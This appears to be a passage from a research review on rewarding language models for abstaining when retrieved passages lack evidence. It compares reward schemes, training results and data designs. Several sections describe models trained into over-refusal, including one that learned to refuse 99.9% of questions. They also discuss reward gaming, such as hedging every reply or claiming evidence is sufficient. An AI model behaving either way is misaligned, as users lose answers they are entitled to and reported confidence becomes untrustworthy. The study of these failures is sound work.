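*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the rewards in the first two rows. Its training method samples several replies to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose a group contains one abstention and three wrong answers. If abstaining earns −1, like a wrong answer, all four replies score the same and the model learns nothing from them. If abstaining earns 0, the average is −0.75, so the abstention is above average and becomes more likely. In a group with one abstention, two correct answers and one wrong one, the average is 0.25, so the abstention becomes less likely. Comparing replies within a group therefore pushes the model towards the 50% threshold without anyone measuring what it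 knows.

These results are for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved passages, averaged over four sets of questions. Abstentions are the responses left after subtracting correct and wrong answers.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Abstaining earns −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Abstaining earns 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The model trained with a neutral reward gave 7.8 fewer correct answers and 28.9 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than the model that almost never abstained. That is an improvement if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good. The figures combine questions that the passages answered with questions they didn't, so they can't show how many refusals were unnecessary.

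The reward alone doesn't determine how often a model abstains. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one small model, trained on medical multiple-choice questions, went from never abstaining to always abstaining as the reward for abstaining rose from −0.5 to 0.3. At 0.3, a slightly larger model abstained only 41% of the time. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), abstaining earned as much as a correct answer, so a model could get the maximum reward by always abstaining. Yet the trained model abstained on 55.2% of one set of questions and 27.5% of another. The paper's explanation is that the model could earn the reward with the least change to its behaviour by still giving the answers it was confident about.

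### Why reasoning training reduces abstention

Developers train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers to problems in maths and other subjects where a program can check the result. If every training problem has an answer, abstaining is never rewarded. This fits the finding in *AbstentionBench* that two reasoning models abstained less than the models they were built from.

The team also tested the Tülu models, whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on example replies and then on preference data, which marks one reply as better than another, improved abstention on most kinds of question. The final stage, which rewarded checkable answers, reduced it. But on questions whose accompanying text lacked a necessary detail, abstention had already dropped sharply after fine-tuning on example replies, perhaps because those examples contained few questions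 of this kind. Reasoning training therefore can't be the only cause of the problem with adjacent passages.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) found that rewarding models for correct maths answers cut their refusal rates by more than 80%. The researchers then had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of the training problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a number, and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Doing this to 10% of the training problems raised one 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on unanswerable maths problems from 1% to 81%, but lowered its accuracy by 2 percentage points on school maths and 8 on a small set of competition problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model barely improved, refusing 4% of the unanswerable problems.

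The same 7-billion-parameter model also refused 94% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 1%, although it had trained only on maths. But all five answerable test sets were in maths and physics. A model that refused factual questions indiscriminately would have scored just as well, so the result is weak evidence that training on maths teaches a model which factual questions to decline.

Reasoning models often notice the missing information and then carry on. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the gap. They designed a reward that penalises whatever follows:

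reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the reply is right, 0 if not) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first one that mentions missing information. If a model first mentions the gap in sentence 5 of 20 and correctly abstains at the end, it scores 0.625. If its reasoning ends after sentence 6 instead, it scores about 0.92.

Training four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with this reward made them abstain more often on unanswerable questions and shortened their reasoning by 44% on average. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. A plain reward for correct answers and correct abstentions also improved abstention and preserved accuracy equally well, so the extra term's main advantage is shorter reasoning.

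### How a small reward can make a model refuse everything

Rewarding a model for refusing is riskier when it also has to learn to search. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer multi-step questions by searching Wikipedia. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal a fixed amount. When a refusal earned 0.05, the model learned to refuse 99.9% of questions. Without any reward for refusing, it learned to answer 49.3% correctly. In theory, the 0.05 reward should have led it to answer whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being right.

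*KARL* (2026) describes how such a collapse happens in models that answer without searching. Early in training, when the model is rarely right, many groups of sampled replies contain only wrong answers and refusals. Refusing is the best reply in those groups, so it becomes more common before the model has learned to answer. Once every reply in a group is a refusal, all the replies earn the same reward, and training no longer pushes the model back towards answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* derives several failures of this kind mathematically.

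Zhang and colleagues also made 30% of the training questions unanswerable. A model that learned to search from scratch then refused 52.2% of the test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. A model that had first studied 5,000 examples of good searches refused only 1.8%. It had almost never refused before training on the unanswerable questions, so there were probably too few refusals to reward. Song and colleagues may have avoided this problem because all of their prompts invited the model to reply "I don't know".

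Zhang and colleagues' solution is to set a different reward for each question. They first estimate the model's chance p of answering it correctly, and then pay this for a refusal:

refusal reward = 1 − p^γ

The developer chooses γ, which the team calls the "courage" factor. If p is 0.3 and γ is 1, refusing earns 0.7 and answering earns 0.3 on average, so the model should refuse. If γ is 0.2, refusing earns about 0.21, so the model should try to answer. A second adjustment lowers the reward whenever the model refuses more often than expected. The table compares rewards for the model that was trained on good searches.

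| Reward for refusing | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Set for each question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

The adjustable reward gave about four more correct answers per 100 questions than the fixed one, with nearly the same number of errors. This is a clear improvement, but the adjustable reward trains the model to refuse questions it finds hard, which may not be the ones that lack evidence. The laptop question looks easy, and a model that usually answers questions about returns correctly would earn little for declining it.

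### Rewarding evidence and abstention together

A reward can also depend directly on whether the passages contain the evidence. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to judge this before it answers. If it judges the passages sufficient, it must quote the supporting sentences and then answer. Otherwise it must give a disclaimer and may add its best guess from memory.

The grader awards points in stages: 0.5 for a reply in the right format, then another 1 for correctly judging whether the evidence is sufficient. If the model correctly judges the evidence sufficient, it earns more for an accurate quotation and answer. The grader ignores any guess that follows a disclaimer, so the model gains nothing by relying on memory.

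To create the training examples, the team ran several search systems on each question. They made sure the supporting passages were present in half the examples and replaced them with distracting ones in the other half. Here are results on HotpotQA, including two earlier training methods for comparison. ARENA's reward does not account for missing evidence, while TrustAlign trains models to prefer well-supported replies and appropriate refusals.

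| Model | Training | Correct when evidence was present | Declined or gave a disclaimer when it was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| | TrustAlign | 11.5% | 96.6% |
| | ARENA | 90.5% | 38.7% |
| | GRACE | 91.6% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 27.4% | 89.2% |
| | GRACE | 88.9% | 44.6% |

For Qwen, GRACE gave the best balance, but the gain over the untrained model was small. The gain was much larger on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, where the disclaimer rate rose from 42.2% to 74.9% while correct answers fell from 78.8% to 74.3%. Llama became far better at answering but gave half as many disclaimers on HotpotQA. The same reward can therefore raise one model's disclaimer rate and lower another's.

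The scoring favours answering. Let s be the model's estimate of the chance that the evidence is sufficient, and x the extra expected reward for the quotation and answer. The model maximises its expected reward by claiming sufficient evidence whenever s is above 1/(2 + x). If x is 1, this threshold is only 33%. A developer more worried about unsupported answers could raise the reward for a correct disclaimer.

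### Training the model or filtering its answers

Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to release or withhold a model's answers, leaving the model itself unchanged. In October 2026, they compared this component with reinforcement learning on the same model, Qwen3-14B, without retrieval. Each question came with a required confidence t. A correct answer scored 1 − t, a wrong answer −t and an abstention 0, so at t = 0.85 a correct answer gained 0.15 and a wrong one lost 0.85.

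They tested four versions of reinforcement learning and a simple filter that used the original model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. The trained component, which they call a selector, learned from 8,000 graded answers. They did all the training and calibration on TriviaQA, then ran everything unchanged on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. The scores below are averages over two values of t, 0.65 and 0.85.

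| Method | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open score | Share of NQ-Open answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the required confidence | −0.141 | −0.279 | 74.1% |
| Best version of reinforcement learning | 0.009 | −0.023 | 48.5% |
| Simple filter | 0.024 | −0.031 | 63.6% |
| Trained selector | 0.042 | −0.012 | 43.0% |
| Declining every question | 0 | 0 | No answers |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved on the original model, but on TriviaQA even its best version scored below a filter that needed only 500 graded answers for calibration. The differences among the four reinforcement learning versions varied too much from run to run to show which was best. The selector did better than both the filter and reinforcement learning. It also trained faster, taking under 2 hours for three runs, while reinforcement learning took nearly 24 hours for twelve.

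This doesn't show that reinforcement learning is weaker in general. Each run used only 504 questions, while the selector used 2,000. Terven and colleagues also point out that if every sampled reply to a question is an answer, changing t shifts all the scores by the same amount. Comparing replies within the group then cancels the penalty, so the model learns nothing about when to abstain.

On NQ-Open, no method beat declining every question. The selector still ranked answers fairly well, but it was too confident about them. At a required confidence of 65%, about 54% of the answers it released were correct, and at 85%, about 66% were. Part of this apparent overconfidence came from the grading, which rejected some correct answers that used different wording. After a partial human review, the selector's score rose to −0.004, which is still no evidence that it was better than declining every question.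 A retailer that calibrates a filter on general trivia should expect it to be similarly overconfident about returns policies, and should recalibrate it on questions about its own documents.

### What training data for responsiveness would need

All of these methods teach a model to recognise missing evidence or its own uncertainty. To prevent silent substitution, training also has to teach it to compare the conditions in a question with those in a passage. The most direct way is to train on pairs of questions that share a passage but differ in one condition. If the passage is the retailer's online policy, the model should answer "How long do I have to return a laptop I ordered online?" but not the same question about a laptop bought in the shop.

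That pair alone would teach a bad shortcut, because the model could learn to decline whenever it reads the word "shop". The training set also needs the shop's policy, with the same two questions:

| Question about | Online policy in the prompt | Shop policy in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A laptop ordered online | Answer | Decline |
| A laptop bought in the shop | Decline | Answer |

Each question now appears once with a passage that answers it and once with a passage that doesn't, and each passage appears once with a question it answers and once with a question it doesn't. Neither the question nor the passage alone predicts the right response, so the model has to compare them. The set should also include differences between question and passage that don't affect the answer, such as the colour of the laptop. Otherwise, the model may learn to decline whenever a detail in the question is absent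 from the passage.

When the model should decline, the target reply depends on whether the passage contains something else useful. If the online rule might help, the target should be a disclosed alternative, and otherwise a plain abstention. The disclosed alternative should identify the missing rule and keep the word "online" next to the 30 days. In reinforcement learning, a disclosed alternative must earn less reward than a correct answer when the passage does answer the question. Otherwise the model could get the same reward by hedging every reply.

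Researchers have tested several of these parts separately:

| Part of the training data | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The same question with and without its evidence | Li and colleagues removed unsupported answers when all the support was missing, but not when some remained. |
| On-topic passages in the examples to decline | Li and colleagues found them far more effective than passages from other questions. |
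| Questions edited to remove one necessary detail | Song and colleagues restored refusals in maths. |
| A disclaimer followed by a best guess | Zhao and colleagues rewarded the disclaimer but did not score the guess. |
| Answerable and unanswerable questions about one passage | SQuAD 2.0 has these, but not in pairs that differ in a single condition. |
| Matched pairs of questions and passages, as in the laptop table | None of these experiments used them. |
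| Disclosed alternatives as target replies | None of these experiments used them. |

A language model could write the paired questions cheaply, as GPT-5.4 wrote the neighbouring questions for *Lazy Grounding*, but people would have to check them. When Song and colleagues reviewed a sample of o3-mini's edits, they found that about 13% did not produce a valid unanswerable problem. In a training set, each such error could reward a model for refusing a question it should answer.

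The test should also include kinds of condition that the training left out. For instance, a developer could train on pairs that differ in place or date and test on pairs that differ in product type. Li and colleagues' model made no errors on the kind of gap it had trained on but failed on most of the others, so a test that used only familiar conditions could miss a similar failure.
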